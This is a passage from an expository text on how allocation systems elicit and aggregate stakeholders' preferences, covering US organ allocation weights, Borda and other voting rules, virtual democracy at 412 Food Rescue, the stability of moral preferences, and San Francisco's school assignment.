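The network's kidney committee was to consider these weights alongside its own priorities and the legal requirements, then select sets of weights to simulate. The network did not put the original weights directly into a formula. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) describes the first such simulations and the committees' plans for a second round.

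Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, report that a new algorithm cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They present results from 50,000 simulated kidney policies and four policies that strike different balances between the objectives. Committee members could explore the results on an interactive website. Designers can therefore ask people to judge results instead of weights. Few people can tell what a weight of 15% on distance would do, but a committee member can compare two policies and say which has the better results. The housing officials in Los Angeles found the same kind of comparison manageable.

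Another reason to look at results is that an attribute's influence depends on both its weight and its rating scale, which determines the share of the available points each patient gets. If every patient earns between 90% and 100% of the points for survival, a weight of 25 can separate them by at most 2.5 points. When the lung committee reconsidered distance in November 2025, it examined several scales together with several weights. According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025), one scale reduced the points for distance to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, and another reduced them to 25%. A public exercise that covers only weights leaves the scales to the committee.

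Lung allocation has used a composite score since 2023. The network's board set the current weights in an emergency vote on 20 November 2025, after federal officials linked the score to a rise in organs placed out of sequence. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the change.

| Part of the lung score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
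| Expected survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes matching difficult | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and previous living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Ease of placement | 10% | 15% |

The board voted 30 to 2 to raise one weight and cut the others in proportion, although its lung committee had advised caution. According to the board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that point. But it voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that 15% would be the most responsible figure if the board decided it had to act. In the committee's simulations, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

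HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the network, announced in May that the new weights were in effect and that the public could comment until 3 July. Many commenters objected that the weights had taken effect before the public could comment, and one organ procurement organisation asked the board to explain why it had departed from its experts' recommendation. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, argues in its campaign *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the new weights put efficiency above medical need. Under the board's resolution, the change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

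Work on continuous distribution for the other organs has stalled. HRSA states in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it told the network to pause development until the network had dealt with organs placed out of sequence. The kidney weights that 431 people helped to shape in 2022 were therefore still not part of a policy in January 2026.

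## Combining many people's judgements into one objective

The transplant network calculated two sets of weights from the same answers in the kidney exercise, one by counting every participant equally and the other by counting every group equally. Neither average is a mistake, but they differ in how much one person's judgement counts relative to another's, and participants were never asked how much it should. Any aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences or judgements into one ranking or one set of weights, involves a choice about how much each person's judgement counts.

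### What every ranking rule gives up

Suppose three stakeholders rank three pantries. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't determine where the van should go.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can have all of these properties:

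- It accepts whatever rankings people submit and always returns a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Designers therefore have to choose which property to give up. Majority votes on pairs lack the first, and the Borda rule, which the food project used, lacks the third. With m options, the Borda rule gives each person's top choice m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to zero, then adds up each option's points.

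The Borda count gives a pantry one point for each pantry that a person ranks below it. Suppose three people rank the pantries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If C is closed and the program leaves it out, A gets 3 points and B gets 2, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B's win in the first count can be defended on the grounds that the two people who put A last may dislike it strongly, but C's position between A and B is a poor measure of how strongly anybody feels. The list of open pantries changes from one donation to the next, so designers who use Borda need to decide whether the program drops closed pantries before or after it counts the points.

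Arrow's theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If stakeholders differ only in λ, the weight on driving time in the pantry formula, majority votes cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person whose λ is in the middle. Neither result is guaranteed when people can disagree about several weights, as they could about the food project's eight features.

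### Adding up people's gains

Rankings do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another. A designer who collects cardinal preferences, which measure that strength, can add them up, but the sum is meaningful only if the units are comparable across people.

In the earlier example, one plan left two pantries with welfare levels of 9 and 1, and another left both at 4. The utilitarian sum was higher under the first plan, 10 to 8. If the second pantry had reported on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the levels would be 9 and 10 under the first plan and 4 and 40 under the second, and the sum would be higher under the second, 44 to 19. The egalitarian choice would also switch, from the second plan to the first. The Nash product would still be higher under the second plan, because multiplying one pantry's figures by ten multiplies both plans' products by ten. But the Nash choice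 does depend on where each scale starts. If the second pantry added 10 to each of its original figures, the product would be higher under the first plan, 99 to 56.

A survey cannot establish whether a 10 from one pantry means the same as a 10 from another. Designers choose a convention, such as giving everyone the same scale, and that convention determines how much influence each person has. The same issue arises with models fitted to comparison queries. In the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models, a person who answers very consistently gets larger weights than a person who wavers, even if both give need and distance the same relative importance, so averaging the raw weights would give the consistent person more influence. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same total size removes that advantage, but it also treats someone who barely cares like someone who cares a great deal.

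Voting by rank avoids these comparisons but can lower total welfare. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits the loss for Borda when there are many voters and their choices are noisy in the way that Bradley-Terry assumes. The best option's total utility is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) times that of Borda's winner, where β is larger the more reliably people choose the option they value more. The limit is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5. More reliable voters allow a worse result because their choices give less evidence of how much they care. That evidence comes from people wavering between options of similar value and rarely wavering between very different ones, and reliable voters waver less.

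### Averaging exchange rates

Averaging can also fail arithmetically, because the result depends on which type of patient is used as the unit. Suppose one voter considers saving a patient of type A worth saving two of type B, and another considers it worth only half as much as saving one of type B. Measured in Bs, the mean value of an A is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Measured in As, the first voter values a B at 0.5 and the second at 2, so the mean value of a B is also 1.25. The group therefore values an A more than a B by the first average and less than a B by the second.

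Conitzer says that if one unit of A is worth x units of B, and one unit of B is worth y units of C, then one unit of A should be worth xy units of C. Even when two voters each meet this condition, the arithmetic means of their judgements can break it.

| | A in units of B (x) | B in units of C (y) | A in units of C (z) | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
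| Arithmetic mean | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The geometric mean multiplies the n voters' figures and takes the nth root. It meets the condition whenever each voter's figures do, because the product of everyone's z is the product of everyone's x times the product of everyone's y. For the two voters who disagreed about A and B, it gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1, whether A is compared with B or B with A.

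The choice of mean can decide where a van goes. Suppose one stakeholder's λ is 0.01 and another's is 0.06. Their arithmetic mean is 0.035, which sends the van to pantry A. If the charity had instead asked how many minutes of driving one point of need is worth, the answers would be 100 and about 17. Their arithmetic mean is about 58, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.017 and sends the van to pantry B. With the geometric mean, λ is about 0.024 whichever way the charity asks, so the van goes to B.

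Very small answers have a great influence on the geometric mean, which is a serious weakness. In the earlier example of five people who honestly favoured a λ of 0.035, pantry B's manager got the van by answering zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Even an answer of 0.0001 would pull it down to about 0.011. Such answers have little effect on the median, but the median can break Conitzer's condition when there are three items. If three voters report x as 1, 2 and 3 and y as 3, 2 and 1, both medians are 2, so the median of z, the product of x and y, should be 4. The voters' z values are 3, 4 and 3, so their median is 3.

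All of this assumes that an objective can simply add up the values of the patients saved. Conitzer considers that a natural starting point with significant limitations, and wants frameworks that can express richer ethical theories.

### Models that vote on every case

Designers can also keep each person's model separate and hold a simulated vote on each decision. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. A program learns a model of each person's preferences, predicts what each person would want in the case at hand, and combines the predictions with a voting rule. The people themselves don't have to be available when a donation comes in at short notice.

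*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* applied the idea to an extreme case, a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. It used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, which shows people such dilemmas. Each visitor made about 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the few dozen the paper suggests.

Because there are so many voters, the system merges the models it has fitted for each person into one summary model, which it uses to work out how the population would vote. The paper proves that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. Under the usual models of noisy choice, the option with the highest average value in the summary model wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Such rules include Borda and ordinary plurality voting.

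This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the summary model has already treated disagreement between people as random variation around one set of weights. Merging people's judgements is the step that determines which values the system follows. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this step for a system that averages people's weights. The car would then multiply each option's features by the average weights and choose the option with the highest total.

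Suppose 60% of stakeholders have a λ of 0.01 in the pantry formula and 40% have a λ of 0.05. They disagree about a pair of pantries whenever the tipping point lies between those two values. If the charity decides each pair by a majority vote of their models, the majority wins every disputed case. If it averages the weights instead, λ is 0.026, and the minority wins the disputed cases where the tipping point is below 0.026. This would be 40% of them if the tipping points were evenly spread. With more features, the share of disputed cases the minority wins need not match its share of stakeholders. Averaging gives the minority more influence here, but it applies a λ that no stakeholder holds.

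Predicted votes are sometimes wrong, so designers need a rule whose result doesn't change easily when they are. Kahng and colleagues proved that Borda is robust to prediction errors and that a wide family of rules based on pairwise majorities is not. Intuitively, if 51 out of 100 people prefer pantry A to pantry B, two wrong predictions can reverse that majority. Under Borda, the gap between A and B also depends on how many other recipients come between them in each ranking. With hundreds of recipients, that gap can be too large for a few errors to reverse, even if the vote between A and B is close. A few errors can still reverse a narrow Borda lead, like B's 7 points to 6.

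Borda also did well in the simulations of *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (2026), where voters repeatedly choose policies. It was the most robust of the classical rules at intermediate levels of complexity. The simulated voters were sincere, so the result does not show how well Borda works when people misreport their preferences.

### How the food project built its voters

Lee and colleagues used virtual democracy at 412 Food Rescue, with eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one), six donors and all three staff members who oversaw matching. Fifteen of these 23 participants completed every individual session. All three staff members stayed to the end, but four of the six donors did not, mostly because people's schedules or jobs changed.

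Participants could build two kinds of model. One was learned from their answers to comparison queries. For the other, which the researchers called an explicit-rule model, they scored each feature on a printed list, for instance giving more points for a higher poverty rate. They tried their rule on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparison queries to retrain the learned model.

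The researchers later showed each person both models as graphs, labelled "Model X" and "Model Y", along with every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model as the better account of their beliefs, and five chose their own rule. Fourteen of them completed the accuracy test from the first section, which covered both models.

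| | Learned model | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Lowest and highest | 56% and 94% | 68% and 92% |
| People it predicted better | 10 | 3 |

The two models tied for the remaining person. The learned model's lead is modest and may be partly due to timing, since Lee and colleagues note that many participants built that model last. The test also used comparison queries, the same kind of question the learned model was trained on. Having both models was useful because the explicit rule predicted 80% of the choices for the volunteer whose learned model predicted only 56%.

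Not everyone chose based on accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his explicit rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers. One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others. When she had to write a rule, she decided size should not matter.

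The most awkward case was a staff member who made allocation decisions. Comparison queries reminded her of daily operations, so she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote her own rule, she favoured recipients in poorer areas. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked the model based on her written rule because it pushed her to think beyond operations. The two models predicted 92% and 86% of her test answers, so both seemed to describe her well. Her model also carried more votes than almost anyone else's, so the type of question the researchers chose could affect where food went.

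Building the models also corrected some of the staff's assumptions. Some volunteers cared most about short drives, as the staff had expected, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member wondered whether she had only been hearing from the volunteers who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other, for example about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

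### How many votes each group got

All but one of the participants who discussed how much each person's model should count thought it should depend on the person's role. The researchers asked them to divide the voting power among the four groups, averaged the answers, and split each group's votes evenly among its members.

| Group | Share of votes | Models in the final system | Votes per model, out of 100 |
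|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

With equal votes, the staff would have had 13% of the vote. Participants gave them more because the staff run the service and know all of it. Almost everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest or joint smallest share, because donors have no part in what happens after the food leaves them.

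The percentages understate the staff's influence. When the program compares just two recipients and each group is united, the staff lose only if all three other groups oppose them. This may be the right arrangement for a charity whose staff have to make the service work, but it is still a decision about power, and the researchers needed an aggregation rule to make it. They used a plain average, which gave every participant an equal say in whether votes should be equal. Staff made up a fifth of those who finished.

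Lee and colleagues think that people could hardly gain by misreporting, because each model is used in many decisions that nobody can foresee. That seems too confident, because the manager of a remote pantry in a poor area could gain by always favouring need, as in the earlier example, without foreseeing any particular decision. A better safeguard is that one recipient's model has only about three votes in a hundred.

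For each donation, the dispatcher's screen showed a recipient's Borda score and its average rank in each group. Borda tends to favour recipients that most models rank fairly high, and the top twelve often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see what each group had wanted most. One volunteer trusted the organisation less because she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her, but she still considered the program fair.

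### The test on past donations

The researchers ran all 23 models on 1,760 donations the charity received between March and August 2018, when 380 recipient organisations were eligible. For each donation, the program excluded recipients that could not take that type of food or were open for less than two hours between the donation and 6 p.m.

| | Dispatchers' decisions | The models' decisions |
|---|---|---|
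| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient taking all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

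Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the models spread donations almost as widely as chance would while favouring poorer areas. The drives also became shorter, which was surprising because the charity had feared that fairness would take more of its volunteers' time.

The comparison probably overstates the program's advantage. The dispatchers' record reflects everything that happened on the day, whereas the simulation applied only some of the limits they faced. Their decisions were also easy to improve on. Lee and colleagues attribute the skewed distribution partly to memory, since dispatchers tended to think of recipients they had used recently, and almost any formula that counted past donations would have corrected that.

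For the same reason, the test is weak evidence for the voting itself. The researchers compared the models with dispatchers and with chance, but not with a simple, sensible formula written by one person. Since the program did better on both need and distance, the results also do not show whether it weighed the two correctly. The evidence that people accepted the process is more direct. Every participant said that involving several groups made the program seem fairer, although the group was small and its members had volunteered and were paid $10 an hour.

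### Keeping disagreement in the program

Borda uses everyone's model, but it still produces one compromise for each case. A designer might instead want different people's views to prevail in different cases. Freedman (2020) tried this in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, using the survey of 289 people that produced the patient scores in the previous section.

Those scores describe the public as if it were one person. A young, healthy light drinker always wins a tie against a young, healthy heavy drinker, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. Freedman estimated a distribution of weights instead of a single set, using a model that economists commonly use to study consumer demand. In this model, each person places their own weights on a patient being 30, rarely drinking and having no history of cancer. She assumed that each weight follows a bell curve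 across the population.

Each time a new patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from the distribution and uses them to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights do not depend on the donor's own views. As before, the scores only break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants.

Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times for each of three programs, and all three matched about 62% of patients. She compared the programs by the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 to 8, under the weights drawn for the donor. The median average rank was 4.06 when every patient had equal weight, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with the varying weights.

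The last program was almost guaranteed to score highest, because it optimises the same sampled weights that the measure uses to score every program. A stronger test would be to ask a new group of people which program's results they prefer. The simulation does show that using the single set of scores almost always led to a match for patients with the top profile, while varying the weights brought their match rate closer to everyone else's without reducing the number of transplants.

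The method keeps a range of views, but it doesn't keep groups distinct as the food project's separate votes did, because it fits a bell curve, which has only one peak. If half the public felt strongly that heavy drinkers should wait and half felt as strongly that they should not, the curve would be highest in the middle, at a view nobody holds, and the program would often draw weights that represent neither group. Separate models for each group would avoid this.

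Random draws may also be unfair to patients, because two people with the same profile and medical prospects could get different priority if the program drew different weights. Some people will see this as a reasonable lottery between moral views, and it does prevent one majority from winning every tie, but a patient who lost might prefer a rule that somebody could explain.

### Letting users report on the objective itself

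So far, users and stakeholders have supplied weights for an objective whose general form the designers chose. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes that users also report what they think the system should pursue. Under the usual form of objective, a food pantry can report only how much it values each kind of food, so it has no way to report that it also cares whether others go short.

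In their framework, the designers list several possible objectives, and each user reports how to combine them. The program then maximises the sum of the users' combined objectives. Their main example is inequality aversion, with a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v = u − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here u is the value a user gets from their own share, α is how much they mind being behind others, and β is how much they mind being ahead.

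Suppose pantry A values a divisible load of fresh food at 0.9 and a divisible load of tinned food at 0.1, while pantry B values them at 0.8 and 0.2. The usual program gives each load to the pantry that values it more, so A gets all the fresh food and B gets all the tinned food. If both pantries report 0.1 for α and β, the program moves about 41% of the fresh food to B, which makes the two pantries equally well off.

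| | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Sum after subtracting for inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual program | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Program with reports on inequality | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The new allocation scores 0.04 lower on the old measure and 0.10 higher on the users' own measure. Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss, as a share of the total, rises at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not grow with the number of users. Imposing a strict fairness condition on everyone can cause a far larger loss. They cite a result that the loss from requiring envy-free allocations of divisible goods grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of people.

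Individuals can still lose heavily. In the example, A's value falls from 0.90 to 0.53. With n users, the one who loses most can end up with almost as little as 1/n of its previous value, even if nobody minds inequality very much. This happens when everyone wants the same things and the usual program gives nearly all of them to the user who values them slightly more. In that case, the old allocation may be harder to justify than the new one.

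People can also gain by exaggerating when they report on the objective. Suppose A does not mind being ahead and B's true α is 0.02. This is too low to change the allocation, because moving fresh food to B improves the objective only if A's β and B's α add up to at least about 0.06. If B claims an α of 0.1, B's value rises from 0.20 to 0.53. The paper discusses ways of eliciting truthful reports. Its analysis is entirely theoretical, and it assumes that people can put a number on their dislike of inequality, which seems harder than choosing between two allocations.

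Designers still decide which objectives users can combine. They also decide to add up the results, which brings back the problem of comparing one user's units with another's.

### People without a vote

The recipient organisations' clients had the most at stake of all 412 Food Rescue's stakeholders, but none of them took part in the study or built a model. Seven of the eight recipient organisations in the study served people, with about 1,170 clients a month between them, and the eighth was an animal shelter.

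Lee and colleagues relied on the recipient organisations' staff to represent clients, partly because the questions concerned how the service operates. Earlier interviews had suggested that clients knew little about this, because the organisations do not display where their food comes from. The charity also held no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons.

These reasons are fair for a first trial, and a pantry's staff probably do know how many of their clients have a kitchen. The same reasons are weaker grounds for leaving clients out of a judgement about priority. Someone who depends on donated food can judge whether a large pantry in a moderately poor area should come before a small one in a very poor area without understanding dispatching. Staff also have their own interests, such as deliveries that suit their opening hours.

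The participants differed from the clients in other ways. The charity recruited donors, volunteers and recipient organisations by email from its contact list, and all but one of the participants were white. Of the sixteen who answered a questionnaire about themselves, fourteen had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average household income was $65,700, compared with a median of about $41,000 in the areas that the recipients served. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely, including among clients, and to add an educational component.

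If clients had joined, someone would still have had to decide how many votes to give them. The participants divided the votes according to operational knowledge, which would probably have put clients near the bottom with the donors, whereas a division based on who bears the consequences would have put them at the top. None of the 15 people who could have chosen between those principles was a client.

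## Whether reported preferences show what people want

Giving the pantries' clients a vote would serve them only if their answers showed what they want. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that systems built on preferences rely on three assumptions:

- Each person has fixed preferences over the available options.
- Those preferences contain all of the person's relevant values, needs and goals.
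- Some way of combining everyone's preferences shows what is best for the group.

One case study is San Francisco's system for assigning children to schools, which the school board voted to redesign in 2018. The best evidence on the first assumption comes from kidney allocation, where researchers have asked people the same question many times.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session and varied the layout so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

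The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, all of whom had answered at least half of the questions. In the second study, each repeated pair of patients appeared twice per session, so a person who finished saw it 20 times. A person's stability is the share of their answers to a repeated pair that favoured the patient they chose more often. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more than the other.

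| Repeated pairs in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First hard pair | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 53% | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 72% | 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. If a person is 86% stable on a pair, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time. A survey that includes each pair only once cannot detect this.

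Participants split almost evenly on the second hard pair, but most of them each leaned clearly toward one option. If everyone had been undecided, average stability would have been close to 59%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between people, which an aggregation rule can at least take into account.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all of their sessions. Even for a simulated person who followed one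 fixed rule, single-session models agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the small number of answers per session.

Instability also limits how accurate a model can be. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14% of the time. Some of the errors in the food project's models may have come from participants answering inconsistently.

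Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried to improve predictions by adding a measure of stability to a model of the whole group. They appear to have used data from the same survey, so their results are not independent evidence. Across two data sets and three learning methods, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. Sheraz and colleagues fairly call their results "somewhat mixed". Even a clear gain would not have shown which of a person's conflicting answers the system should follow.

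These were small samples of mostly American online workers with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might be steadier, or less steady.

### Slips, indecision and changes of mind

A person may give different answers because they made a slip, because they cannot decide, or because they have changed their mind. Designers should respond differently to each, but a stability score does not always distinguish them. Suppose three people see the same pair in ten sessions:

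| Answers in order | Stability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A B A A A A A | 90% | A slip |
| A B A A B A B B A B | 50% | Indecision |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | A change of mind |

The system should ignore the slip and follow the third person's later answers. It has no preference to follow for the second person. The order of the answers distinguishes these cases, although real sequences are seldom this clear. Repeating a question within a session also helps. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six pairs of patients twice in every session. Someone who gives two different answers in the same session has probably not changed their moral views in between.

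Careless slips don't seem to explain most of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found. On the second hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Complexity doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in five features, as many as the hard pairs.

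A better explanation is that people wavered when the two patients seemed nearly equal to them. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). The test is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights. Still, the result is consistent with the longer response times, and indecision probably accounts for much of the wavering.

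This is a difficulty for the adaptive methods described earlier, because answers are both most informative and least stable near the point where a person would switch from one option to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues note that indifference can be part of a consistent way of deciding. A person who considers two patients equally deserving may choose one patient one day and the other the next without contradicting themselves.

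### When the model is wrong about how people decide

A program may also treat a person's consistent answers as inconsistent. Suppose a volunteer sends the van to the needier pantry whenever the need scores differ by at least 0.2, and otherwise to the nearer one. She chooses a pantry with a need score of 0.75 that is 40 minutes away over one with a score of 0.5 that is 10 minutes away, so λ in the pantry formula must be below about 0.008. She also chooses the pantry with a score of 0.5 over one with a score of 0.65 that is 15 minutes away, so λ must be above 0.03. No λ fits both answers. The program will treat at least one of them as an error, although she would give the same answers every time.

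People seem to use rules of this kind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Two of the three comparisons came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues and were chosen because many people had wavered on them.

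Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant gave waiting time more weight when patients were otherwise similar. A linear model can't represent any of this. For example, it would give a patient with four dependents twice as much credit for them as a patient with two, while several participants would have given both the same.

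The explanations people give an interviewer may not accurately describe how they decided. Many participants also said that adding up weighted features best described their method, although they could give only relative weights, and linear models predicted best in the food project. A linear model may therefore be good enough for ordinary cases but go wrong where a threshold matters.

The interviews also help explain why people counted heavy drinking against a patient, which the original kidney survey left open. Some interviewees saw drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for past conduct. Both groups might choose the same patient in a survey but disagree about one who had stopped drinking years ago. A program trained only on their choices could not predict that disagreement.

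Four of the 20 people changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. Two did so when the interviewer asked for their reasons for or against considering dependents. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change them. Someone who guesses at the missing information may guess differently the next time.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research from psychology and economics and conclude that people often form preferences while answering, instead of retrieving them from memory. For instance, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. This is a strong objection to treating every answer as a measurement of an existing preference, but it doesn't make all answers arbitrary. On the easy kidney pairs, participants gave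 the same answer at least 99% of the time.

### San Francisco's 72 elementary schools

School choice tests the second assumption, that preferences contain everything that matters to people. From 2011, families in San Francisco could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and a strategy-proof mechanism then assigned the places. Oversubscribed schools gave priority first to siblings of current pupils and then to children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reduce segregation and give all children fair access to good schools.

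For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed 13 parents and analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

| | Children with area priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Received their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined (average) | 45% | 57% |

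Judged by first choices, the system served disadvantaged children extremely well, but they still went to schools with lower test scores. The researchers acknowledge that test scores are only a rough guide to what a school offers. Parents may have good reasons to choose a school with lower scores, but the district couldn't learn those reasons from the ranked list.

A family may put a nearby school first because it can't easily reach the others. One mother had no car and a child with special needs, and when a district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill, she knew she couldn't manage that walk in the rain. Concern about racism can lead to the same choice. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council said that Black children still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms. A family that puts a nearby school first for either reason is reporting the best option it has,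 but the district sees the same first choice it would see from a family that loves the school.

The researchers suggest that longer lists may be a sign of strategic behaviour among better-off families, but that inference seems weak. The mechanism was strategy-proof and didn't limit list length, so an honest list could be long. Families with a 96% chance of getting their first choice also had little reason to research a seventh school.

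### Expressiveness, cost and collectivism

A later study, *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023), adds interviews from neighbouring Oakland. The researchers deliberately recruited families of color and low-income families there, whom the San Francisco interviews had mostly missed. They use the 27 interviews from both cities to define three properties of a preference language, their term for a reporting language.

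Expressiveness is the range of needs that people can communicate. Robertson and colleagues stress that the same form can be more expressive for some people than for others. A family with a car and flexible working hours can rank schools by how good they are, while a family without them has to weigh teaching, travel and safety in a single ranking and may find no school on the list that meets its needs. A district that sees few applications from poorer areas to a strong school may respond by sending out more leaflets, even though the families need a bus to get there.

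Working out what one wants and putting it into the required form takes effort. One San Francisco parent said that touring schools was "like a full time job". Tours often took place during working hours, and online information was scattered and inconsistent. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Parents who couldn't get good information relied on friends and Facebook groups, where a school's reputation could be based more on stereotypes than on knowledge. Until recently, San Francisco parents also had to hand in their lists of schools in person.

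Collectivism is the extent to which combining individual preferences can achieve a goal the group shares. It is the hardest of the three to improve by changing the form, because each family answers only about its own child.

Designers often have to balance how fully people can express their preferences against the effort required. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools. Parents would no longer have to research 72 schools, but the district could match them only on factors it had data on, and it may have no data on whether a child will feel safe. Written descriptions read by a language model could cover more needs, though they would also reflect what parents had heard on Facebook.

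### When everyone gets their first choice

San Francisco's experience counts most against the third assumption. Robertson and Salehi report that the district's schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice. Neither a better algorithm nor more honest reports would have solved this, because families' rankings differed by race and income.

In December 2018 the board found that segregation had increased since the assignment system began, and voted to replace it. Many schools had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods. Families' choices probably made some difference, because schools that took the children who lived nearby would have been about as mixed as their neighbourhoods. The timing alone does not prove that the assignment system caused the increase, since the city and its schools were changing in other ways.

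Most of the parents interviewed knew that integration was one of the system's aims, and many supported it in the abstract, even if their choices might suggest otherwise. Parents may be willing to choose an under-resourced school only if other families do the same, but they can't state that condition in a ranked list. They can each choose sensibly, given what they expect others to do, and still end up with schools that few would have chosen if they had decided together.

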